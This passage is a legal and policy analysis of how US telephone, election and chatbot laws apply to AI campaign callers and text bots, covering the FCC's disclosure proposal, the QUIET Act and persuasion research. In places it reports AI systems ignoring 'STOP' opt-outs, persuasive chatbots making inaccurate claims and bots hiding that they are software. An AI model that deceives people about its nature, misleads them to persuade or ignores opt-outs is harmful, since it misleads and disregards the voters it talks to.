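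A campaign agrees to these rules by contract when it signs up with a texting company, which has accepted them in order to reach the carriers' customers. A carrier can block a sender that breaks the rules, but a voter can't collect $500 for the breach.

Conversational AI makes the opt-out rule harder to apply. A texting platform can easily recognise the word "stop" and block further messages before it reaches the AI, but a voter in the middle of an argument is more likely to write something like "I've heard enough, leave me alone". Whether the texts then end may depend on how the campaign set up its software, and a campaign that wants to persuade people has some incentive to let the AI try once more.

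Phone makers can also limit political texts. RumbleUp, which sells peer-to-peer texting, wrote in 2025 that Apple was planning an option to move texts from unknown senders to a separate inbox. It assured customers that texting that follows best practices "remains legal, deliverable, and highly effective". *Duguid* supports the claim that it is legal, but whether it is deliverable and effective depends on companies that can change their filters at any time.

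## Chatbots that voters open or meet online

In January 2024, as Steve Kramer was preparing the fake Biden calls, New Hampshire voters could visit Dean.Bot and have a spoken conversation in real time with an AI imitation of Dean Phillips, one of Biden's challengers. NY1 (2024) reported that the bot came with a disclaimer that it was an AI tool.

Silicon Valley entrepreneurs Matt Krisiloff and Jed Somers founded We Deserve Better, the super PAC that hired the startup Delphi, which built Dean.Bot on OpenAI's ChatGPT. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise unlimited money but must work independently of the candidate it supports. Hedge fund manager Bill Ackman gave the committee $1 million, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI suspends bot developer for Democrat presidential candidate Dean Phillips*.

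OpenAI suspended Delphi's account before the primary, despite the bot's disclaimer. In a statement to Reuters that Rappler published, the company accused the developer of "knowingly violating" its rules against political campaigning and against impersonating people without their consent. Delphi said it had mistakenly thought OpenAI's terms allowed the bot.

### Why telephone law stops at a web page

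The TCPA restricts people who make calls. Dean.Bot imitated a real politician in an artificial voice, but it never called anyone. Visitors opened a web page and heard it over the internet, much as they would hear a video.

The committee therefore did not need visitors' consent under the TCPA. The law also did not require the bot to identify who was responsible for it or to stop when asked, and it did not limit how often the bot could talk to the same person. A campaign could owe millions under the TCPA for calling mobile phones with an AI voice without consent, but it would owe nothing under that law if the same people opened a web page and heard the same software make the same arguments.

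A voter who calls a campaign and reaches an AI voice is probably in much the same position as a visitor to Dean.Bot, because the voter made the call.

Telephone law matters again if the campaign later uses the voter's number. Suppose a chatbot offers an election day reminder and asks for a mobile number. A voter who enters one has probably consented to reminder calls, so a campaign could use a web chat, which requires no consent, to collect consent for AI voice calls. But a voter who only wanted a reminder could fairly say they had not agreed to a call about tax policy. The campaign would be safer if the chatbot asked specifically about AI calls and kept a record of the answer.

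### What AI companies allow

OpenAI would still prohibit Dean.Bot. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* forbid using its services for public-facing campaign chatbots, for automated campaign outreach, or to decide which voters get which message. Campaigns may use its tools for internal work, such as research and planning, and for help with a speech that a person will deliver. OpenAI says it wants to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI. It repeated the ban on mass campaign messaging two weeks before the 2026 midterms, in an update to *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026).

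OpenAI's ban covers individualised campaign messages "even if a human reviews them before they are sent". A campaign that has a worker click to send each AI-written text strengthens its position under the TCPA but still breaks OpenAI's rules.

Anthropic has moved in the other direction. In June 2024 it banned any use of its models to promote a candidate or solicit votes. Users complained that its broad restrictions also got in the way of policy research and civic education, according to Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025). Since September 2025 the company has instead restricted uses that are deceptive or disruptive, or that involve voter targeting. By April 2026 it was testing whether its models would help with legitimate election requests, such as "creating campaign content" (Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards*, 2026).

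Anthropic's *Usage Policy* now forbids bots that claim to be human, false information about candidates, and mass automated messages to voters that "conceal their artificial origin". A campaign could apparently build a chatbot on Anthropic's models if it disclosed that the bot was AI and kept its answers accurate. A new Dean.Bot would be a harder case, because the policy also forbids systems that falsely appear to speak for a real candidate. The committee could point to its disclaimer, but visitors might still have thought Phillips had approved the bot.

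These rules can work quickly, as they did with Delphi. But they bind only a company's own customers, and a voter can't sue to enforce them. A campaign can also avoid them by running an openly available model on its own computers.

### When the voter sends the first text

Most of the campaign chatbots that reporters described in 2026 worked by text. Convos, one of the companies that sell them, builds each bot from a candidate's website, past remarks and talking points. In Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court race, a Democratic-aligned group hired Convos to text more than 1 million voters. The texts led to more than 10,000 conversations in less than three weeks, according to Deseret News (2026).

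The Republican strategist Eric Wilson told NPR that a person almost always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over when the voter replies (Javaid, 2026, *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*). The campaign starts those exchanges, so the autodialer rules apply to its opening text as usual. A voter can also start an exchange, perhaps by texting a number on a poster. Convos' co-founder, Tom Carroll, told Deseret News that anyone who has received one of its texts can write back with a question at any time during the campaign.

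A 2026 airline case gives some idea of how a court might treat an exchange the voter starts. Sait Kurmangaliyev texted Delta Air Lines to cancel a flight and ask for a refund. Its virtual assistant told him he couldn't have one, then asked him to rate the service from one to five. He replied "STOP", and the assistant repeated the question. He replied "5", and it followed up again. He sent "STOP" a second time, but the assistant continued until the conversation expired. Weeks later, he texted "STOP" once more, and Delta replied that this was not a subscription and that it would send nothing further.

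Kurmangaliyev sued Delta under the TCPA without a lawyer, and a federal court in New York dismissed the case. TCPAWorld's *DELTA STICKS THE LANDING* explains that the court found that a text has no artificial voice because it makes no sound, and that the complaint included no facts suggesting an autodialer. Kurmangaliyev had also failed to answer Delta's arguments on either point.

TCPAWorld puts a lot of weight on Kurmangaliyev having texted first. That probably made the court less sympathetic to him, but Delta would have won on the other grounds even if it had started the conversation. The case therefore only weakly supports a general rule that the TCPA does not cover exchanges the recipient starts.

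If a voter texts a campaign to ask where a candidate stands on abortion, the campaign can argue that the voter has consented to an answer, so it can reply even if its platform is an autodialer. That argument is weaker if the software texts again three weeks later to ask for a vote. If the platform is not an autodialer, the campaign needs no consent for either message.

As with other campaign texts, the TCPA does not require the campaign to identify itself or disclose that software wrote the answer. It gives the voter a right to end the exchange only if the campaign needed consent. The carriers' guidelines do tell bulk senders to honour the word "stop", but Delta's assistant missed that exact word twice.

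### Bots that approach voters online

A bot can also contact a voter first without using the telephone network, for example by replying to the voter's post on a social network or sending a WhatsApp message. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that campaigns in India and Brazil rely heavily on messaging apps. They also cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI for two-way text conversations with the public.

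The FCC requires carriers to block texts that claim to come from certain numbers that should never send any, such as unassigned ones. The Congressional Research Service points out that this requirement covers ordinary texts and picture messages but leaves out iMessage, WhatsApp and Rich Communication Services, a newer messaging standard, because the FCC does not regulate them as telecommunications services.

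That gap probably matters more for impostors than for real campaigns, because a campaign that sends ordinary texts from its own working number would not be on the blocking list anyway. The finding concerns blocking, so it does not settle whether the TCPA's consent rules apply to internet messaging.

For written messages, the answer may not matter much, because a campaign that messages people from a list probably isn't using an autodialer, whichever service carries the message.

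A more important question is whether the TCPA covers AI voice calls made through WhatsApp. The law restricts calls to a "telephone number assigned to" a mobile service, and a WhatsApp account is tied to a telephone number. A voter could argue that the call used that number, rang on the same phone and was as disruptive as an ordinary call. The campaign would reply that it had called an account on an app, which the person could use without mobile service. Both arguments are reasonable, and no court appears to have chosen between them. If the campaign's argument won, it could use an app to make AI voice calls to strangers without their consent.

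The TCPA does not require consent, disclosure or an opt-out for replies and direct messages on social media, because they do not involve a telephone number. A voter can block the bot's account, but telephone law does not prevent the campaign from contacting the voter again from another account.

### California's bot law

California has a law written for bots like these, and it covers attempts to influence votes as well as sales. It took effect in July 2019, when the main worry was automated accounts on social networks.

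The law applies only to someone who uses a bot to communicate online with a person in California and intends to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity. The user must also intend to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication, in order to influence a vote or encourage a purchase. A campaign that hides that its bot is software, but uses it to make only accurate arguments, therefore has a good defence.

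A prosecutor could answer that a false identity is sometimes part of the content. If a bot writes, "I've taught in Fresno for twenty years, and this levy would save my school," the lie about being a teacher is part of its case for the levy. The prosecutor's argument is much weaker if the bot only calls itself Ashley and lists the candidate's policies.

The definitions also make it unclear which chatbots the law covers. A bot is an automated online account for which "all or substantially all of the actions or posts" do not come from a person. This fits an automated account on a social network. But a campaign whose worker approves every reply could argue that a person was responsible for the posts, and the maker of a website chatbot could argue that it isn't an "account". "Online" means on a public-facing website or application, including a social network, so an ordinary text conversation may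 fall outside the law.

Javaid reports that campaigns in California and North Dakota must tell recipients in their first message if they are talking to a virtual assistant. That is sensible advice for a California campaign, but the state's 2019 law imposes no general duty to disclose. It makes disclosure a defence if the disclosure is clear and conspicuous. Dean.Bot's disclaimer would probably have met that standard if visitors could easily see it.

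The bot law does not specify an enforcer or a penalty. California's attorney general and local prosecutors could try to use the state's unfair competition law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, but they would have to persuade a court that a campaign's conduct was a business practice. Private plaintiffs can sue under that law only if they have lost money or property, and a voter who was only misled usually hasn't. There seems to be no public record of anyone enforcing the bot law against a campaign.

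### Newer chatbot laws

Several states have since passed disclosure laws that are easier to enforce, but the best known deal with commerce or companionship. Maine's 2025 law covers chatbots used in trade and commerce that could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking they are human. Unlike California's bot law, it does not require proof that anyone meant to deceive. Utah's 2024 law covers consumer transactions and certain licensed occupations.

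Asking for a vote is not a consumer transaction, so these laws do not cover campaigning, for much the same reason that the federal do-not-call rules don't. If a campaign's chatbot sold T-shirts in Maine, the campaign might have to disclose during the sale that the chatbot was software. That duty would probably end once the conversation turned to the election.

New York and California also regulate companion chatbots, which are designed to form a continuing relationship with the user. Marty Santalucia, whose firm Vector Political sells AI texting, told Javaid that some people talk to its bots "for hours". Even so, a bot that answers questions about a candidate's record is unlikely to count as a companion. A campaign's bot would be more likely to count if it remembered a voter's troubles and kept asking about them.

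If North Dakota's rule works as Javaid describes, it may matter more to campaigns than broader consumer laws in other states. New Jersey may also soon require campaigns to disclose when they use generative AI to give voters election information.

### How well chatbots persuade

The case for regulating these conversations depends partly on whether they change people's minds. In experiments they do, at least for a while.

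The largest test is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. They recruited 76,977 British adults for three experiments with 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a political statement, chatted for an average of nine minutes with a model that was trying to persuade them, then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

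The average version of the chatbot moved people 9.4 points towards its side. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among those who disagreed at the start. In two of the experiments, chatting with a model was 41% and 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message the same model had written.

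The models were most persuasive when they used facts, or claims that sounded like facts. Telling them to concentrate on information made them 27% more persuasive than telling them to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the participant's views or background added less than half a point on average. This result suggests that a campaign gains little from knowing a voter's age and party before the chat begins, although Carroll told Deseret News that personalisation will become necessary in political campaigns. Answering the voter's own question may be more useful, but the experiments did not isolate that effect.

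Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which reply would change someone's mind, and used it to choose the best of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the effect of a small, openly available model from about 6 points to 9, making it roughly as persuasive as a much larger commercial model. A campaign that OpenAI had banned could therefore still build a persuasive chatbot, though it would need some technical skill and a lot of data from earlier conversations.

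The more persuasive versions tended to be less accurate. The researchers checked 466,769 claims, using software they had tested against professional fact-checkers, and rated 81% as accurate. The share of accurate claims from one version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers told it to concentrate on information. In the most persuasive combinations, almost 30% of claims were inaccurate.

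The false claims were probably a by-product, because one model did not become significantly more persuasive when the researchers told it to make things up. This is a problem for a law like California's that depends on intent. A campaign might tell its chatbot to use plenty of facts and never ask it to lie, yet the chatbot could still mislead thousands of voters without anyone knowingly deceiving them.

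Voters may not notice inaccurate claims either. In 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between how many of a persuader's claims were inaccurate and whether people felt it had lied or made things up.

Those experiments also compared AI with skilled humans in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

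The AI's advantage came largely from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write at roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

Campaign texts are short. Carroll told Javaid that Convos advises its bots to open with a sentence, introduce themselves and ask a question. A bot that keeps its messages this short may lose much of its advantage over a very good volunteer, although a campaign can run thousands of bots and is unlikely to find thousands of champion debaters. A chatbot on a website can write longer messages, so AI may persuade best in the setting that telephone law does not cover.

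Most of the effect fades. In the 2025 paper, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 paper, which had a longer follow-up, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable by then. A campaign would therefore do better to have these conversations in October than in spring.

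Views on British policy questions are also easier to shift than views of a famous candidate. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that argued for candidates in real elections. Among about 2,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. One supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by around 10 points. Chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than the others in all three countries.

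### What paid participants cannot show

People in these experiments had agreed to take part and were paid, unlike voters who get a text from a campaign. Most voters ignore such texts. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would keep up long, demanding political conversations with AI outside a survey.

The vendors' own figures support that doubt. Santalucia told Javaid that 5–10% of people respond to Vector Political's texts, and that 10–20% of those who respond exchange ten or more texts. So only 0.5–2% of the people it texts have anything like the conversations in the experiments.

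In Wisconsin, Convos had about one conversation for every 100 voters it texted. Even if each conversation was with a different voter and moved that person's opinion by 10 points, which is probably generous, the average shift among everyone texted would be only 0.1 points. Chris Taylor, the candidate Convos supported, won by a large margin, so the chatbot is very unlikely to have decided the race.

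The people who do reply may also be unusual. Someone who opens the chatbot on a candidate's website is probably already interested in politics and may well be a supporter, so the chatbot might be more useful for getting that person to vote or volunteer than for changing their mind. The experiments mostly measured opinions, and someone can rate a candidate a few points higher without voting differently. In a real campaign, the other side can also reply, perhaps with its own chatbot.

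The experiments are still relevant to the law because a small average effect could matter in a very close race, and the share of voters who reply could rise as people get used to talking to AI. A misled voter also has a fair complaint even if the election result would have been the same.

A campaign could get better evidence by choosing at random which voters to text, then surveying those it texted and those it didn't, and checking public records of who voted. Campaigns may not be eager to publish the results, since vendors told Javaid that their clients are reluctant even to say they use the software.

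## Proposals to make AI callers identify themselves

Ashley told voters that it was an AI volunteer, though no federal rule required it to. In August 2024, the FCC proposed requiring such a disclosure, but it does not appear to have adopted the rule. A bill in Congress would go further, but it has made no visible progress.

### What the FCC proposed

The proposal, FCC 24-84, would define an "AI-generated call" as, roughly, a call or text in which software processes natural language and uses machine learning or other "computational technology" to produce what the recipient hears or reads. The definition covers only outbound calls, so a campaign could still have an AI answer its phones without telling callers.

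The proposal would add a disclosure when a campaign asks for consent to automated calls. According to the FCC's summary, the campaign would have to disclose that agreeing "may include consent to receive AI-generated calls". The draft rule is stricter and would require callers to disclose that they "intend to use" AI-generated voice or text. A statement of intent would give supporters a better idea of what to expect, because a campaign could put "may" on every sign-up form whether or not it planned to use AI.

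The campaign would also have to disclose the AI voice at the start of each call. This duty would be part of the FCC's existing identification rule, which covers calls whether or not they need consent. A campaign using Ashley for the three calls it may make to a landline without consent would therefore have to make the disclosure.

A carelessly worded provision in the draft would require callers to disclose "whether" a call uses an AI voice, so a candidate who had recorded a message in person might have to announce that the voice was not AI. A footnote in the FCC's full document clarifies that the agency didn't intend this.

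The proposed rules are much looser for texts than for calls. The consent notice would apply only to autodialed texts, and the texts themselves would not have to mention AI. Since *Duguid*, few campaign texts count as autodialed, so a campaign could have AI text a million people on a voter list without ever disclosing it. *Political Consultants Fight FCC Move to Restrict AI Robocalls* (Bloomberg Law, 2024) reports that Microsoft wanted the FCC to leave out AI texts altogether because consumers are "unlikely to mistakenly assume they are communicating with a human". That argument seems less convincing now that campaigns use text bots trained to sound like the candidate.

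The FCC also proposed an exemption for people with speech or hearing disabilities who use an artificial voice to make calls. They would not need consent or have to follow the identification rule, and nobody would ask them to prove a disability or count their calls. The exemption would not cover calls that contain advertising or telemarketing.

Apple told the FCC about an iPhone feature that lets people at risk of losing their speech keep a synthetic version of their own voice. A campaign volunteer who used it to phone voters would apparently be exempt, because asking for a vote isn't telemarketing, but a disabled telemarketer like the one the defendants in *Braver* imagined would not be. InnoCaption, which captions phone calls for deaf people, told the FCC that the agency's rules should not keep people who use such technology out of sales jobs.

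The FCC intended the exemption for calls in which the person with the disability is "present and communicating", so a campaign could not use it to have Ashley make calls on a disabled volunteer's behalf.

### Three calls under the definition

If a candidate let her campaign clone her voice to read a script urging people to vote, the FCC's proposed rule would require the campaign to disclose the AI voice. The campaign would not have to do so if she recorded the script herself, even though voters would hear the same words in much the same voice. The rule also would not cover a human impressionist, so Kramer could have avoided it by hiring one to imitate Biden. The FCC singles out AI because, it says, tools such as voice cloning make fraud more likely.

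An interactive agent with an invented voice, such as Ashley, is an easier case. The definition plainly applies because software produces and speaks every sentence. Ashley's introduction would probably have satisfied the duty to disclose at the start of the call. To call mobile phones, the campaign would also have had to tell people about the AI and then get their consent.

The hardest case is a human volunteer who phones voters and reads lines that ChatGPT wrote. The American Association of Political Consultants' *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on First AI-Generated Robocall & Text Rules*, a letter opposing the proposal, argues that the proposed definition could cover such a call. The wording does allow that reading, since an AI has produced text for someone to communicate to a voter.

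But meeting the definition would not be enough to create a duty to disclose. The disclosure at the start of a call applies only to artificial or prerecorded voices, and the volunteer's voice is neither. The consent notice applies only to calls that the consent rules already restrict, and those rules do not restrict live calls that a volunteer dials by hand. The association also claims that a volunteer who sends AI-written texts by hand is "still subject to the proposed rule", although the FCC had limited the rule to autodialed texts.

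A campaign that used an autodialer to connect volunteers to mobile phones would need consent, and it might then have to warn people that AI had written the volunteers' scripts. The FCC could avoid this small problem by limiting the definition to words that software itself speaks or sends.

### The consultants' objections

The association says the rule would make campaigns spend more on legal advice and data management, and expose them to more lawsuits. Campaigns with little money might give up using AI for calls and texts.

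The spoken disclosure, such as "This call uses an AI voice," would add only two or three seconds, and the caller already has to begin by identifying itself. The consent notice could take more work, because a campaign might have to go back to everyone who had agreed to automated calls before the rule took effect. An association of online sellers objected that its members would have the same problem with their customer lists. The FCC had asked whether callers should be able to keep relying on existing consent, which would remove most of this work.

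The consultants also argue that the FCC is regulating the wrong thing, because people can deceive voters without AI and campaigns can use AI honestly. Both points are true. Burkman and Wohl, for example, misled voters with an ordinary recording. But there are reasons to require disclosure besides preventing lies. A voter who spends ten minutes explaining why a school levy worries her might reasonably want to know whether a person is listening.

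Their most testable objection is that voters will hang up at the disclosure and miss the message. The letter contains no figures on this, but other sources provide some evidence.

### Whether a disclosure puts people off

*Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong, Fang and colleagues, 2019), the most relevant experiment, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a sales call from a chatbot or a human worker. When the chatbot did not disclose what it was, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed that it was a chatbot before the conversation, the purchase rate fell by more than 79.7%.

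The disclosure also made calls much shorter. Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Disclosing later in the call did less damage, so a campaign would have good reason to care whether a rule required disclosure "at the beginning".

This finding supports the consultants' fear, but the effect may not be the same size in political calls. The calls were highly structured sales pitches, and buying something is different from listening to an argument about a candidate. Customers who already had experience with AI were less put off, and far more people have that experience now than in 2019.

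Labels seem to matter less on written messages. Gallegos, Shani, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed AI-written policy messages to 1,601 Americans. They told some participants that an expert AI had written the message and others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels did not significantly change that effect or how accurate people thought the message was, even though nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it.

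These results may be compatible, because people in a survey have agreed to read the message, while someone who gets a sales call can hang up as soon as they lose interest. A disclosure might therefore mainly affect whether people stay on the line, and have little effect on how those who stay respond to the argument. If so, campaigns would lose some listeners, but the remaining ones would be no more sceptical of false claims.

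Neither experiment tested an AI persuasion call to voters. In the 2026 experiments with debaters and canvassers, participants didn't know whether they were talking to a machine. A campaign could cheaply test the effect of disclosure by including it in a random half of its calls, then comparing how long each group stayed on the line and what they thought of the candidate a week later.

If many voters hung up when a caller identified itself as AI, that would suggest the information mattered to them. It would not show that the rule was bad. AARP, which represents older Americans, supported the proposal partly because it would give people more control over these calls.

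### A narrower rule

Four consumer and privacy groups wanted the FCC to require disclosure for fewer calls. Saunders and Carter (2024), in *Reply Comments in Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, argue on the groups' behalf that it makes no difference to a patient whether a person or an AI voices an appointment reminder, because a person has decided what the message will say and nobody mistakes it for a conversation.

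These proposals would require the consent notice and the spoken disclosure only when AI converses with the recipient or imitates a particular person, business or government body. Ashley would have to say that it is AI, but a fixed reminder to vote, read in an invented voice, would not need a disclosure. A call in the candidate's cloned voice would need one unless the voter had agreed to calls from her.

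This seems a better rule than the FCC's, because it exempts some of the harmless calls the consultants are worried about and still requires disclosure on the calls most likely to confuse people. It would still produce some awkward cases, because Saunders and Carter count a call as interactive if the AI will ask the recipient questions, which could include an automated poll with a single question.

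They also argue that someone who agreed to prerecorded calls has not agreed to a conversation with AI, and that the right to withdraw consent is of little use if people can't tell which kind of call they are getting.

The part of Saunders and Carter's proposal that could matter most to campaigns is how the disclosure rule would be enforced. Voters might not be able to sue over a missing disclosure, because the identification duties have no damages clause of their own. Saunders and Carter asked the FCC to treat consent to AI calls as covering only calls that include the disclosure. A call to a mobile phone without it would then lack consent, and the voter could claim $500. A campaign that called 40,000 people who had consented to AI calls, but left out the disclosure, could owe $20 million.

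A court might not accept that reading. In January 2025 the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama struck down an FCC rule that would have made consumers consent separately to each company that wanted to send them automated marketing. The Congressional Research Service reports that the court cited agency overreach. Opponents could make a similar argument against the AI consent notice, because it too would add a condition to the "prior express consent" that Congress required.

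The spoken disclosure looks safer because Congress separately told the FCC to set standards for artificial-voice messages that require callers to identify themselves at the beginning. Opponents could still point out that Congress asked for the caller's identity, not the technology behind the voice.

### Finding callers who don't disclose

Callers like Kramer would probably ignore a disclosure rule. Tracebacks and caller authentication can't reveal that a voice is AI, so the FCC also asked about tools that analyse calls as they happen.

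Google was testing a feature that would run on a person's phone and warn of a likely scam during the call. Microsoft had a similar product that ran inside a phone company's network. The FCC asked whether such tools could also detect AI voices. Another company, OriginStory, was developing a way to mark human speech as human at the time of recording, which would avoid relying on AI callers to label themselves.

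Tools that analyse what callers say have to listen to private conversations. The consultants' association warned that an administration could use them to monitor and silence its opponents. Saunders and Carter also opposed letting AI listen to calls across the network. Nathan Simington, then a Republican commissioner, called ubiquitous monitoring for safety "beyond the pale". A tool that a voter chose to run on their own phone would be easier to defend, though it would still analyse the caller's words.

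### The proposal under the present FCC

Brendan Carr, who now chairs the FCC, voted for the proposal as a commissioner in 2024. That vote was to ask for comments and does not commit him to a final rule. In his statement on the vote, he warned against AI-specific rules for problems that also arise without AI, which is close to the consultants' main argument.

There seems to be no record of the FCC adopting or withdrawing the proposal. The Congressional Research Service's May 2026 review of the agency's work on robocalls includes the February 2024 ruling on AI voices but no rule requiring AI callers to identify themselves as AI.

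Carr has focused on other issues. In *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (2026), he calls illegal robocalls the agency's top consumer protection priority and concentrates on phone companies that do too little to vet their customers. According to Kelley Drye's *Look Who’s Calling*, the FCC proposed in October 2025 to loosen several TCPA rules and said it was considering changes to the rule that requires prerecorded calls to give a telephone number. Because the FCC is reconsidering an existing disclosure requirement, it seems unlikely to add another soon.

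Carr has shown interest in a different kind of AI disclosure. Roy (2025) reports in *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says* that the agency would consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, which would override conflicting state rules. Such a standard would not necessarily require campaigns to tell voters anything. Depending on how the FCC wrote it, it might even override some state laws that require chatbots to disclose that they are AI.

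The FCC could also revisit disclosure when it considers Club for Growth's request. Congress lets the agency attach privacy conditions when it exempts calls to mobile phones, so the FCC could allow AI calls without consent only if they disclosed that the voice was AI. But an FCC spokesperson said in October 2026 that the agency had no plans to issue an order on the request, according to EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* (2026).

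### The QUIET Act

The *QUIET Act*, a U.S. House bill, would amend the TCPA to require anyone who makes a robocall using AI "to emulate a human being" to disclose the AI at the beginning of the call or text. Eric Sorensen, a Democrat, and Juan Ciscomani, a Republican, introduced the bill in February 2025.

The bill would cover far more texting than the FCC's proposal because it defines robocalls to include calls and texts that equipment sends to "stored telephone numbers". That is essentially the reading of the autodialer rule that the Supreme Court rejected in *Duguid*. The new definition would apply only to the disclosure duty, so a campaign could still text a voter list without consent. The bill also expressly covers Rich Communication Services, the newer messaging standard that the FCC's text-blocking rule leaves out.

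Equipment that needs "substantial human intervention" to send a message would not count under this part of the definition. But another part covers any call or text that uses "an artificially generated message", with no exception for human intervention. Having a volunteer click to send each AI-written text might therefore not avoid the duty.

The table shows when a campaign would have to disclose AI to the voter during the call or exchange:

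| How the campaign makes contact | FCC proposal | QUIET Act |
|---|---|---|
| An AI voice phones the voter and converses | Yes | Yes |
| A clone of the candidate's voice reads a script | Yes | Yes |
| Software writes texts and sends them to a voter list | No | Yes, if it emulates a person |
| A volunteer sends AI-written texts by hand | No | Unclear |
| A volunteer dials by hand and reads an AI-written script | No | Probably not |
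| The voter opens a chatbot on a website | No | No |

The bill doesn't define "emulate a human being." A text bot that writes as the candidate would surely qualify, but one that calls itself the campaign's assistant might not. Read literally, the bill would require a disclosure at the start of every text, even the tenth in an exchange. A court might accept one disclosure at the beginning of the conversation, but Congress could easily write that rule into the bill.

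The bill has no damages clause for a missing disclosure, so enforcement would probably fall to the FCC and state attorneys general. The bill would also double the maximum penalties for TCPA violations in which the caller uses AI to impersonate someone with intent to defraud or cause harm. Doubling the maximum would make little difference to someone like Kramer, who has refused to pay his existing penalty.

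John Curtis, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *QUIET Act* (2025) on 4 December 2025. Deseret News (2025) quotes Curtis as saying AI could bring "incredible amounts of good" but bad actors would take advantage of it. The bill went to the Senate commerce committee the same day, and Congress Docket's *QUIET Act* (2025) lists no later action.

### H.R. 334

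The Congressional Research Service calls the other House bill, *H.R. 334* (2025), the Creating Legal and Ethical AI Recordings Act, but the bill is narrower than that name suggests. Introduced by Representative Rick Allen in January 2025, it would add one parenthetical to the TCPA, specifying that the FCC's standards for artificial-voice systems cover those created with generative AI, "for example voice cloning".

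Those standards require callers to identify themselves and to release the line within five seconds of learning that the person has hung up. The FCC says the identification rules already apply to AI voices. H.R. 334 would add AI to the statute, which could keep AI voices covered if a court rejected the FCC's interpretation. The bill would not require anyone to disclose that a voice is AI.

The bill could also affect lawsuits over consent in a way its sponsor may not have intended. Voters who sued would argue that the bill shows Congress considers AI voices artificial. A campaign could reply that Congress added AI to the provision on technical standards but not to the one that requires consent. Adding the same words to both provisions would prevent that argument.

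### What happens in January 2027

As of May 2026, neither chamber had held a hearing specifically on robocalls in this Congress. If Congress does not pass the bills before its term ends in January 2027, they will lapse and their supporters would have to reintroduce them. An earlier bill with much the same disclosure duty, AGORA's *Do Not Disturb Act* (2024), has already lapsed this way.

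## Election laws on AI content and their free-speech limits

Congress has left its AI disclosure bills in committee, but most states have passed laws on AI in elections. Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026), using a count by the National Conference of State Legislatures, reported in August that 29 states had such laws in effect. Courts had permanently blocked two more, in California and Hawaii. In September a federal judge stopped Montana from enforcing its law against one political group.

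Most election laws on AI content apply regardless of the equipment a campaign uses, so they could fill gaps in telephone law. But legislators wrote them mainly to stop fake videos and recordings of candidates, and few cover software that argues with voters without imitating a real person's voice. Some are also open to First Amendment challenges, for reasons courts gave in earlier cases about political robocalls.

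### What the state laws have in common

Only five states had a law on election deepfakes before 2024, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen's *25 States Enact Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes*. These laws typically cover false but realistic depictions of real people during a set period before an election, and either require a label or ban the material.

Hawaii's law, which a court has since struck down, was fairly typical in what it covered. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the law covered material that supported or opposed a candidate or ballot question and showed someone saying or doing something they never said or did, convincingly enough to fool a reasonable viewer or listener. The restriction ran from February of each election year until the general election and did not apply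 to material with a disclaimer that met the law's specifications.

Most states whose laws apply only for a set period before an election use 90 days, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*. Texas uses 30 days. Most states require a label, but Axios lists Minnesota, Texas and Maryland as banning political deepfakes, with Maryland's ban applying all year. MultiState adds Oregon to the states with bans, but Axios lists it as requiring labels. Some states require proof that the person meant to deceive, while others penalise anyone who should have known the material was fake.

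### Why an invented voice falls outside most of them

The fake Biden calls are close to the case these laws were written for, because Steve Kramer cloned a real politician's voice two days before a primary. A deepfake law could have penalised the cloned voice, whereas the FCC's case depended on the false caller ID. But Texas's 2019 ban would not have covered the calls, because it applies to deepfake videos and Kramer's message was audio.

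Ashley is different because its voice belonged to nobody. Hawaii's definition required a depiction of speech or conduct "in which the depicted individual did not in fact engage", and Ashley depicted no individual when it told voters that it was an AI volunteer. The definition probably also wouldn't cover campaign software that introduced itself as Carol, a retired nurse from Harrisburg, if no such Carol existed, because the campaign would have lied to the voter without faking a real person's words.

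Suppose the software then told the voter, falsely, that the opposing candidate had voted to close a hospital. A prosecutor could argue that this "depicts" the candidate doing something that never happened. That argument stretches the word well beyond its usual meaning, and legislators don't seem to have intended it. The Montana Legislature, in the preamble to its act, described the danger as deepfakes that "falsely depict a candidate's speech or action" and compared them to a video of someone speaking under threat. An ordinary false statement about a voting record doesn't resemble that, whether a person or a machine makes it.

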